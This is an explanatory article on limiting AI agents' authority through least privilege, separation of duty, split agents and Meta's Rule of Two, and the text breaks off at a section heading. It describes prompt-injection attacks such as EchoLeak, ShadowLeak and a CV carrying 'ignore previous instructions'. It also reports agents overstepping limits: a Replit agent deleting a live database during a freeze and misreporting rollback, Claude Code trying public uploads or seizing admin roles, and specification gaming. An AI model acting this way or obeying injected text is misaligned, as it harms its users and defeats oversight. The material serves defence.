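# Dividing authority among AI agents and restricting where they are installed

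## What an agent's authority consists of

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs, often without a person approving each step. Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Office agents read mail, book meetings, look up customer accounts and sometimes approve payments. An agent can do whatever its permissions allow, so whoever deploys one has to decide how much it may do and which machines it may run on.

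Engineers and security agencies disagree about how to manage an AI agent's authority. Some would split the work among several narrow agents. Others would keep a single agent and enforce its limits from outside the model, for example in the operating system. Some would give one agent broad authority and supervise it, and others would keep agents off sensitive devices altogether. Many organisations combine these approaches. All of them depend on knowing what effects an agent can have, which is hard to tell from its settings.

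### The parts of an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partner agencies in four other countries, describes an agent as a large language model joined to external tools and data sources, memory and planning workflows. An agent's authority depends on the model, its tools, the credentials it acts with and the text it reads.

The model by itself only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns that text into action. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and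 queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, after which much of the prompt may be material the user never wrote or saw.

A tool is a function that the agent can call, and some tools let it do far more than others. Bolin's sample configuration includes a weather lookup, which returns a forecast, and a shell, which runs commands on the local machine. The shell can do nearly anything the user's own account can, unless something outside the model prevents it.

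Many tools also need a credential, such as a secret key or token, which agents use to prove their identity to services and to one another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal credentials when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. A payment system that receives a request with a valid key has no information about why the model made the request.

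The holder of such a credential is a principal. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability". Both people and agents can be principals. If three agents share one key, however, they are a single principal to the payment system, and nobody can tell from its log which of them acted.

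### Instructions and data in one stream

Everything an agent reads goes into the same prompt as its instructions. An attacker can therefore place text in something the agent will read and get the model to follow it as an instruction. Security researchers have called this attack prompt injection since 2022.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. He needs no access to the recruiter's system to do this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar attack by email, in which the text of a phishing message causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. They list web search results as another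 source of malicious instructions.

David C's title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent the older attack by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database engine cannot treat the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. The system converts the whole prompt into tokens, which are numbers standing for pieces of text, and the model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can the database attack.

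Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and data. In the OpenAI interface that Codex uses, each item in the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Developers also train models to prioritize genuine instructions over anything in the data that resembles one. These measures can make attacks harder, but they still rely on the model, which is the component under attack, to respect the marking.

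Reports from 2026 give little sign that prompt injection is going away. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quoted Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes lists of common software security risks, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. In November, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz warned that a large collection of test attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

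David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection could be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The damage then depends on what those tools can do.

### Permission and authority

An agent's authority is everything it can bring about, directly or indirectly, whereas a permission is a specific grant to use a tool or access a resource.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) explains the difference between permission and authority with two users, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a certain file and Bob does not, but Alice may send Bob messages. If she copies the file's text into a message, Bob can read it without either of them breaking a rule of the system. Bob then has authority to read the file without having permission. That authority depends partly on Alice's permissions and partly on her behaviour, so a list of permissions alone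 is not enough to establish it. The list can show that Bob has no such authority if no chain of permitted contacts connects him to the file. Otherwise, it shows only that he might have it.

This gap appears in the ordinary use of agents. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes the coding agent OpenCode, whose Plan mode restricts the built-in file editor but leaves the agent a shell that can change the same files. Codex has a different gap. It runs its shell inside a sandbox, an environment whose limits apply whatever the agent decides, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover add-on tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits. A user who checked only the sandbox settings could easily underestimate what the agent can do.

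An agent's authority also grows when others act on its output. An agent that can only write reports has considerable authority over payments if another agent pays whatever the reports recommend.

### Least privilege, confused deputies and separation of duty

Computer security had rules for limiting authority long before language models existed. The best known is least privilege, which means that each program and user should have only the permissions the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it as a design principle in a 1975 paper. In their airline example, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding clerk can also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to withhold that list from reservation clerks so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

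Agents often have more authority than their job needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Miller and Shapiro note that it is unclear whether least privilege means least permission or least authority, and they use two Unix commands to show that the authority a program needs depends on how its job is designed. The command "cp" copies one file to another, but it receives only the file names and must open the files itself. Because the user might name any file, "cp" needs all of the user's authority over files. The command "cat" can do the same copying after the shell has opened the two files and passed them over, so it could work with access to only those two files. An agent that accepts open-ended requests in plain language is much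 like "cp". Its job might call for almost anything, so least privilege does not restrict it until somebody narrows the job.

Even a sensible permission can cause harm when a program uses it for the wrong person. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file gave that. The compiler had permission to write in the directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

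A confused deputy, in Hardy's sense, is a program with high privileges that someone tricks into using them for a person who lacks them. Slides from Aarhus University (2023) use the previous distinction to describe the user as having authority to write to the billing file but no permission to do so. Hardy considers the code that wrote the output correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. He attributes the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. He proposed that the user give the compiler a token instead of a file name. The token would both identify a file and carry the right to write to it, so a user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

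David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could rewrite its compiler because a programmer could work out which output belonged to the user and which to the company. In an agent, the owner's request and a stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably track whose wishes each tool call carries out.

Separation of duty requires at least two distinct principals to complete a sensitive action. Accounts departments have long worked this way. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* forbids letting the same employee issue a purchase order, match it against the evidence of delivery and the vendor's invoice, and authorize the payment. An employee who wants to pay a fictitious supplier therefore needs an accomplice or a colleague who does not check. In computer security, Chen and colleagues trace the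 rule to work from the late 1980s, beginning with a 1987 paper by Clark and Wilson.

An organisation can satisfy least privilege and still have no separation of duty. For example, a payments agent whose only permission is to release payments has no more access than it needs. But if it can release them without anyone else's approval, a person who deceives it can steal the money.

### The procurement agent

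The agencies' guidance contains a scenario that combines all of these weaknesses, and the following sections use it as a running example. The agencies constructed the scenario as an illustration, so it shows how such an attack could work but not how often one happens. Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published the guidance on 1 May 2026. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as their first joint guidance on securing agents.

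An organisation deploys an agent to handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors on its own. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract repositories. It reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the agent's outputs and trust its actions without checking, so its authority grows even though nobody has granted it a new permission.

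An attacker then compromises a tool in the agent's workflow. The organisation had rated the tool as low-risk, presumably because it considered only what the tool does by itself. The agencies do not specify the tool, but it could be as simple as a service that looks up delivery dates. It is dangerous because it is connected to the agent. The agencies note elsewhere in the guidance that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model along with its results. A compromised delivery service could return a date followed by an instruction to update a vendor's bank details.

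The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The agencies identify this as a confused deputy. The tool is in the same position as the Tymshare user, since it has no permission to touch the money but gains full authority over it through the agent. Separation of duty would have hindered the attack, but here one principal can both change the contract and approve the payment under it.

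No alert goes off. The agent takes each action under its own trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice. The logs accurately record that the procurement agent approved the payments, but to find out where the instruction came from, an investigator would also need a record of what the agent had read.

### How many agents, with what permissions, on which machines

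The organisation could change how many agents it uses, what each may do, or where each may run without changing the other two. People who discuss a case like this often treat these three decisions as one.

Suppose an organization replaces its procurement agent with separate agents for mail, contracts and payments, and gives each one the old agent's key. An attacker who takes over any of them can use the key to do everything the old agent could. If the organization instead keeps the single agent and withdraws its permission to approve payments, an attacker can still alter a contract, but somebody else has to release the money. The result then depends on whether that person checks the contract.

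An agent's authority also depends on the machine it runs on, though this is easier to overlook. On a finance officer's laptop, an agent may be able to reach the officer's files, saved passwords and open browser sessions, even though none of these are among its listed permissions. With the same listed permissions, it can reach much less on a server that holds only what the task requires. If an organisation withdrew the agent's permission to make payments but left it running on the laptop, the agent might still be able to pay through a banking session the officer forgot to close.

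## What goes wrong when one agent can do everything

Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the total damage possible if one agent fails or an attacker takes it over. An agent that can read mail, change databases and make payments has a large blast radius.

Giving one agent broad authority can lead to five main kinds of failure: outsiders hijack the agent, the agent makes mistakes, attackers inherit permissions that were initially too wide, permissions build up over time, and the agent reaches its goals by means that users did not want. Excess authority is the main cause of some of these failures. In others, the model goes wrong first, which can also happen in an agent with narrow authority, and the agent's authority determines how much harm follows.

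### Hijacking

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, disclose confidential files. They called the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot could read the user's mail and any file the user could open, but could not send email. The attacker needed an employee's email address but no account at the victim's organisation.

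The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, its search pulled the email into the prompt alongside internal documents. The model followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, without a click, which sent the details to the attacker's server. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, another for external links and a list of approved sites for loading images. The researchers got past all three, and they bypassed the list by routing the image request through a Microsoft service that was on it.

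Nobody is known to have lost data this way. Aim Security reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and the details came out in June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Copilot had the authority to send data out of the organisation, because the program displaying its answers would fetch a web address that the model had written. An administrator who checked Copilot's permissions would have seen an assistant that could only read.

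No rule kept mail from outside senders out of prompts that also contained internal files. Reddy and Gujral think this separation could have blocked the attack, and they mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. The drawback is that Copilot may overlook relevant information in a customer's email. They also suggest labelling external text and telling the model not to obey it, which is a weaker limit.

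An attacker could hijack a narrower agent in the same way. An assistant with access only to mail would still read the malicious email, but it could leak only other messages, not the organisation's files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers ShadowLeak, a related attack that needed only access to Gmail and the web. A crafted email directed ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its own network records. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

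Some hijackings depend on excess authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. An employee outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If the agent had only the permissions it needed to install patches, it could not have deleted the logs and the evidence in them.

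### Honest mistakes

An agent can also do serious damage without an attacker. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform builds and runs applications from plain-language requests. The agent deleted a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

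When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

The agent was working in a development environment, where programmers build and test software, but it could also write to the production database, which holds the live data. Apparently nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating development and production databases automatically. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that this separation would prevent the failure "categorically".

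Had that separation been in place, the same command would have destroyed only test data. Separation would not help with an agent whose job is to maintain the production database, since that agent needs write access to it. Such an agent could make the same mistake despite its narrow role, and the organisation would have to rely on backups or on a person approving deletions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a comparable near-miss inside the company. During a long session, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check stopped the commands before they ran. Anthropic published the story to promote that check and gave few details, so the cause of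 the error is unclear. The session presumably had permission to stop work across much of the cluster. Restricting it to its own jobs would have contained the mistake without anyone having to recognise the commands as dangerous.

### A broad grant that an attacker inherits

The agent's model played no known part in the April 2026 breach of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies. A Vercel employee had used a work account to sign up for an office product from Context.ai, a small AI company. According to Context.ai's statement, as the security company Field Effect reports it, the employee did this independently and approved "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a corporate customer of Context.ai.

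When someone connects an outside application to a Google account, Google issues the application a token that lets it use the account without the password. The user's approval determines what the application can do with the token. Malware infected Context.ai in about February 2026, according to Trend Micro, and attackers later exploited the company's tokens.

According to Vercel's incident bulletin (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. These held customers' environment variables, settings that a program reads when it runs and that often include passwords and keys for other services. The attacker could read the variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, which could easily have included database passwords.

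Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a small number of others. It told customers to replace any exposed keys. Vercel worked with several other companies and found no sign that the attacker had tampered with the software packages Vercel publishes. It closed the incident on 16 October, about six months after disclosing it.

Allowing employees to connect only approved applications to their work accounts would have stopped this chain at the start. A narrower grant might also have stopped it, but Vercel does not explain how the attacker got from the token to control of the whole Google account, so it is hard to say how narrow it would have had to be.

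The cause here was too much authority. The attacker didn't need to deceive a model, so neither better resistance to prompt injection nor a supervisor watching the agent would have helped. If the product had had access only to the employee's calendar, the same malware infection would probably have exposed only the calendar. Any other application with the same access would have been just as dangerous, but AI assistants are especially likely to ask for broad access because they take open-ended requests.

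### How common excess permissions are

Academic measurements suggest that developers often ask for more access than their tools use. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that connect agents to databases through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for giving agents tools. It identified 272 servers that worked with SQL databases among 10,862 public tool servers, and obtained the code of 254. It then compared the access that each server's setup instructions requested with the operations in its code, sorting both into reading data, changing data and administering the database.

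In 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%), the instructions called for a higher level of access than the code appeared to need. The instructions for 47 servers called for complete control of the database, although 31 of those servers contained only commands to read and add records. One server's instructions recommended an account with unrestricted access for a program that read three tables.

To show the consequences, the researchers set up a reporting tool that was meant only to read data but gave it an administrator's credential. Malicious text in the agent's context led the tool to delete a table of names and email addresses. The database accepted the command because the account had permission to issue it.

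The 81.5% figure describes the access developers ask for. Some users will ignore the instructions and supply an account with less access. The comparison also leaves out queries configured only when the server runs, so a few servers may need more access than their code suggests.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, examined 68,312 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. Their software generated tasks for each skill and looked for actions that the user's request did not authorise. It also reran tasks without the suspect action, and counted the action as excessive if the task still succeeded. It found excessive actions in 6,590 skills, just under 10%. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they confirmed about 94% of the positive findings.

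One of these skills was supposed to record a user's periods of concentrated work and chart them. It also instructed the agent to send the chart, network settings and the user's command history to an outside Telegram account. In most cases the excessive action came from a skill's plain-language instructions rather than its code, so a conventional code scanner would miss it.

The two studies produce very different figures because they measure different things. Most of the excess access that Ma and colleagues found may never be used. It does no harm until it is used by mistake or exploited by an attacker, as happened with the token in the Vercel breach.

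### Permissions that grow and stay

An agent that starts with modest permissions can end up with broad ones. When an agent fails at a task because a system denies it access, the quickest fix is to widen its access. Later the task changes, but nobody withdraws the permission, because an agent with too much access still works. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents' tool servers, describes the same pattern in software development, where developers add permissions for new features but do not remove them when they retire the features.

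Errors do not always lead people to grant an agent more access. A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. The kind of error probably matters, because a wrong answer makes the agent look unreliable, whereas an "access denied" message makes the permission system look like the problem.

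Claude Code's settings show how this growth can happen. The agent asks before it runs certain commands, and if the user keeps approving similar ones, it offers to add a rule so it can run them without asking. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of these settings files from public code repositories. Of these, 22.2% let the agent delete files without asking, while only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding an action. Developers do not normally publish these files, so those who did may be less careful than most.

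Anthropic has more representative data. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic used these figures to argue for replacing the approval prompts, and they measure how many users have such rules, not how many rules each user has. Still, they are consistent with UpGuard's finding that users readily grant standing permissions.

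*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why granting each permission only when the agent needs it is only a partial solution. Suppose an agent has to read a file, change a setting and send a message, and each step requires a different permission. If the agent receives all three permissions at the start, it holds two it does not need at each step, for a total of six. If it receives each one when first needed and keeps it, the total falls to three (none at the first step, one at the second and two at the third). All three are stale, meaning that the agent has already used the permission for the last time. The first arrangement leaves the same number of stale permissions, so granting later removes only the permissions that the agent held too early.

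The researchers made the same calculation for 12 scripted workflows of four to seven steps. The table gives the averages. A permission counts once for each step at which the agent held it without needing it.

| How the agent gets permissions | Unneeded permissions, all steps | Stale permissions, all steps | Permissions left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available, from the start | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
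| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each when first needed, then kept | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen2 7B, a modest language model, in a simulated mail program. The model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the exchange. After sending the reply, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine runs in which the permission to send remained active, and in none of the three in which it had expired. The model completed the assigned task every time. The test covered a single workflow in very few runs, and the expiring permissions relied on a script that specified what each step would need, which an organisation does not have if its agent takes open-ended requests.

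Permissions therefore also need to expire, though expiry is hard to apply precisely. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete and withdrawing elevated rights as soon as a subtask ends. Organisations tend to notice accumulated permissions only when something else goes wrong, as in the agencies' procurement scenario, where the organisation never reviewed the agent's access after deployment. Narrow agents can accumulate permissions too, and if this continues they eventually become broad agents.

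### Reaching a goal by unwanted means

An agent may also do what it was asked in a way its user would not have allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because installing them requires a restart. This is specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal goal but defeats its purpose. The agent in this example should not have had permission to change the update settings, because it does not need that permission to monitor uptime.

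Anthropic reports a case from its own offices in which Claude Code tried to upload a report to an internal drive, failed, and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked this and prompted the user for instructions, so no harm resulted. The session had permission to handle an internal document and, it seems, could also reach the public internet. Blocking uploads to outside sites would have prevented disclosure even if the check had missed the attempt.

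In another case at the company, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role that would have granted full administrative control of the cloud account.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and education to test how often models make this kind of choice. In each scenario, the agent had three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The narrow tools sometimes failed with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often an agent used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

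Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Even the better models turned to broad tools more often after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. The scenarios were simulated and newer models have since appeared, so these rates may not describe current agents. But the tendency to reach for more authority after a setback matches what happened in the failed upload at Anthropic.

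Removing the three broad tools would have made this failure impossible in the test, and the narrow ones could still have done every job once the temporary errors cleared. Removing broad tools is seldom this simple in real work, because some tasks need them. Narrow tools also don't prevent specification gaming. An uptime agent that could only schedule restarts could still keep the system running by postponing every restart.

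## The case for several narrow agents

An organisation can limit the damage from a failing agent by dividing work among several agents and giving each one only the permissions it needs. If one agent handles mail and another handles payments, an attacker who takes over the mail agent can misuse the mail but cannot pay anyone.

The idea is older than today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent pursuing its own goals. People could instead build many services, each performing a bounded task, and combine them as needed. Drexler was mainly concerned with future systems that might surpass people. Engineers who divide authority among agents today usually worry about hijackings and mistakes, but they too expect limited systems to do useful work together without any one of them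 controlling the whole.

### What an organisation gains

The most obvious gain is that a failure does less damage. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, presents this as a matter of reliability in its guidance page *AGENTREL01-BP03 Design specialized agents following actor model principles*. If one program handles mail, contracts and payments, a fault in any of these functions affects the others. AWS recommends giving each agent a single function and access to only the resources that function requires. An agent passes AWS's test if somebody can describe its job in one sentence without using "and", so one that approves purchases and writes to vendors would fail.

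Narrow agents are also simpler to test, AWS notes, because each one handles a small range of inputs and outputs. Their narrow scope makes their permissions easier to judge too. A reviewer can see at once that an agent that files invoices doesn't need to delete database tables, but it is much harder to rule out any permission for an agent whose job is "procurement".

Separate identities make logs more useful. In the procurement scenario, all the fraudulent actions were logged under one agent that had permission to take them. If the mail agent has its own credential, the payment system can refuse its requests, and a refused request is a warning.

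Dividing authority also prevents an attacker from gaining all of it by capturing one agent. An attacker who wants to alter a contract and release a payment under it has to take over two agents, or take over one and use it to deceive the other. Division provides this protection only if each new agent receives part of the old one's authority, not a copy of it. The extra communication between agents can also make the system slower or less accurate.

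In a June 2025 paper excerpted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought it unlikely that general-purpose agents could offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They proposed looking for more limited kinds of agent that can do useful work and still resist prompt injection.

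### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict boundaries between them and controls wherever one agent passes work or information to another. The agencies want developers to make each agent a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. Organisations should keep a registry of approved agents and deny access to any agent or key not listed in it. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and any delegation from one agent to another should have an expiry date.

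The agencies suggest three roles: Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator. They do not define these roles, but judging by the names, an orchestrator assigns the work, a reader takes in material and an actuator carries out actions. In procurement, the reader would open a vendor's email, the orchestrator would decide that it concerns an invoice, and the actuator would pay it.

The agencies recommend that more than one agent approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, because an agent that could decide this might exempt its own actions.

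Requiring approval from several agents is probably a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Separation of duty relies on the second employee judging independently. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same forged invoice may well make the same mistake.

Another of the agencies' scenarios shows how dividing work among agents can fail when the boundaries between them are weak. An organisation uses one agent to sort customer-support requests and others to handle billing and refunds. It connects a scheduling component from another company to the support agent without properly reviewing the component's access. An attacker compromises that component. The support agent still relies on authorisation decisions made when the system started, so the attacker can reach sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the billing and refund agents, because little separates their environments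 from the support agent's.

The agencies also warn that division can make logs harder to interpret. If planning, retrieval and execution agents all contribute to a wrong payment, each may hold only part of the record. Giving each agent its own identity shows which one paid, but not which one introduced the error. The agencies therefore recommend a single log of everything the agents send one another.

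### Counting routes in the procurement example

Counting the direct routes from an agent's sources to its actions shows how much division can achieve. Suppose the procurement agent reads three sources (vendor email, contracts and vendors' bank details) and can take three actions (edit a contract, send an email and make a payment). Text from any source can influence any action, so there are nine direct routes.

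Now suppose the organisation replaces it with four agents. The number of direct routes for each agent is its number of sources multiplied by its number of actions.

| Agent | Sources | Actions | Direct routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original single agent | Vendor email, contracts, bank details | Edit contract, send email, pay | 9 |
| Reader | Vendor email | None | 0 |
| Contract agent | Contracts | Edit contract | 1 |
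| Payer | Bank details | Pay | 1 |
| Sender | None | Send email | 0 |

Together, the four new agents have two direct routes from a source to an action. Vendor email, the source that outsiders can most easily write to, no longer leads directly to any action. The count is a simplification because it treats all routes as equally dangerous. For instance, vendors often draft contracts, so the contract agent, which can edit, may still read hostile text.

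The bigger problem is that these agents have to communicate to do the job. The reader has to tell the contract agent about proposed changes, the payer about invoices and the sender about messages that need a reply. The contract agent has to tell the payer the agreed price and the sender what has changed. The payer has to tell the sender when it has paid.

If all these handoffs carry ordinary text, six of the seven missing routes return indirectly. A vendor's email can again influence contract edits, payments and outgoing mail. Contracts can influence payments and outgoing mail, and bank details can influence outgoing mail. Only the route from bank details to contract edits stays closed. The agents' authority has therefore hardly changed, even though their permissions are still much narrower than before.

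The reading agent's rewriting makes an attack harder, but the attacker's instruction can survive it. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) that if one model's output becomes another's input, a well-made injection can get the first model to repeat the attack in its output.

The organisation can keep most of the benefit by restricting what each handoff may contain. Suppose the reader can send the payer only an invoice number and an amount, and the payer takes the account number from the organisation's own records. A malicious email could then make the payer send the wrong amount, but it could not redirect the money to a new account. The designs below differ mainly in how they restrict the handoffs.

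### Which combinations to avoid

Not every agent needs splitting, so designers want to know which combinations of access are dangerous. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identified three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, telling the agent to send him the private data through the external channel. Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three capabilities in the EchoLeak attack, although its external channel was only an image address.

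A single tool can supply all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is GitHub's official tool server, which could read public bug reports written by anyone, open private code, and publish proposed changes. Vendors usually respond to attacks that exploit the trifecta by closing the channel through which data could leave. They cannot do this for users who combine tools from different suppliers, so Willison advises those users to avoid putting all three parts together.

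Willison has little faith in products that claim to detect injections. He considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in security because an attacker can keep trying. Research from October 2025, which he reported in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), supports him. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapted to each one. The attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the success rates originally reported for attacks on most of them were near zero. Removing one of the three capabilities is a defence that does not depend on recognising the attack.

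Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover harmful actions as well as theft. Meta took the name from a rule for programmers working on the Chromium browser. That rule, as Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes it, allows code to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's version, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

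- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. If a task requires all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and needs at least supervision, for example a person who approves its actions.

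Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email with instructions to collect private messages and forward them to him. Email-Bot has all three properties, so the attack can succeed. The developer could block it by removing any one of them:

- Email-Bot processes mail only from trusted senders, so the attacker's text never reaches it.
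- Email-Bot runs in a test environment without real data, so a successful injection gains nothing that matters.
- Email-Bot sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

Each option has a drawback. An assistant that ignores strangers is little use to a sales team, and one that runs on test data can't help anyone with real mail. The draft check keeps the most functionality but takes up the user's time.

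Meta allows an agent to change properties partway through a session. The agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any malicious instruction from the web would still be in its prompt, but the agent could not send out what it found.

Willison welcomed the rule but soon objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state. He argued that this pair can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and can delete pages from a website might hold no secrets, but a malicious comment could still get it to wipe the site.

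Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the sensitive-access property covers any system that matters, not just private ones. An agent without that property may change things freely only where the changes have no serious consequences, such as in a tight sandbox. On this reading, the website is a sensitive system and the agent has all three properties, so the rule already forbids it to act unsupervised. Meta also relabelled the pairs "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply because designers have to know in advance which systems matter. The organisation in the procurement scenario got this wrong when it rated a connected tool as low-risk.

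Meta acknowledges other limits. The rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege. The Replit agent that deleted a live database apparently had no untrustworthy input, so it would have complied with the rule. A design can also satisfy the rule and still fail, because users may confirm a warning without reading it. Some popular uses do not fit the rule, such as background tasks where asking a person to approve each step is disruptive or ineffective.

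Applying the rule also takes care when several agents work together. Each of the four procurement agents appears to have at most two of the properties. But if the reader sends the payer free text based on a vendor's email, the payer, which already has access to bank details and the power to pay, is also processing untrustworthy input. Checking the agents one at a time would miss this unless the organisation counted messages from the reader as untrusted.

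### Hiding untrusted text from the model that acts

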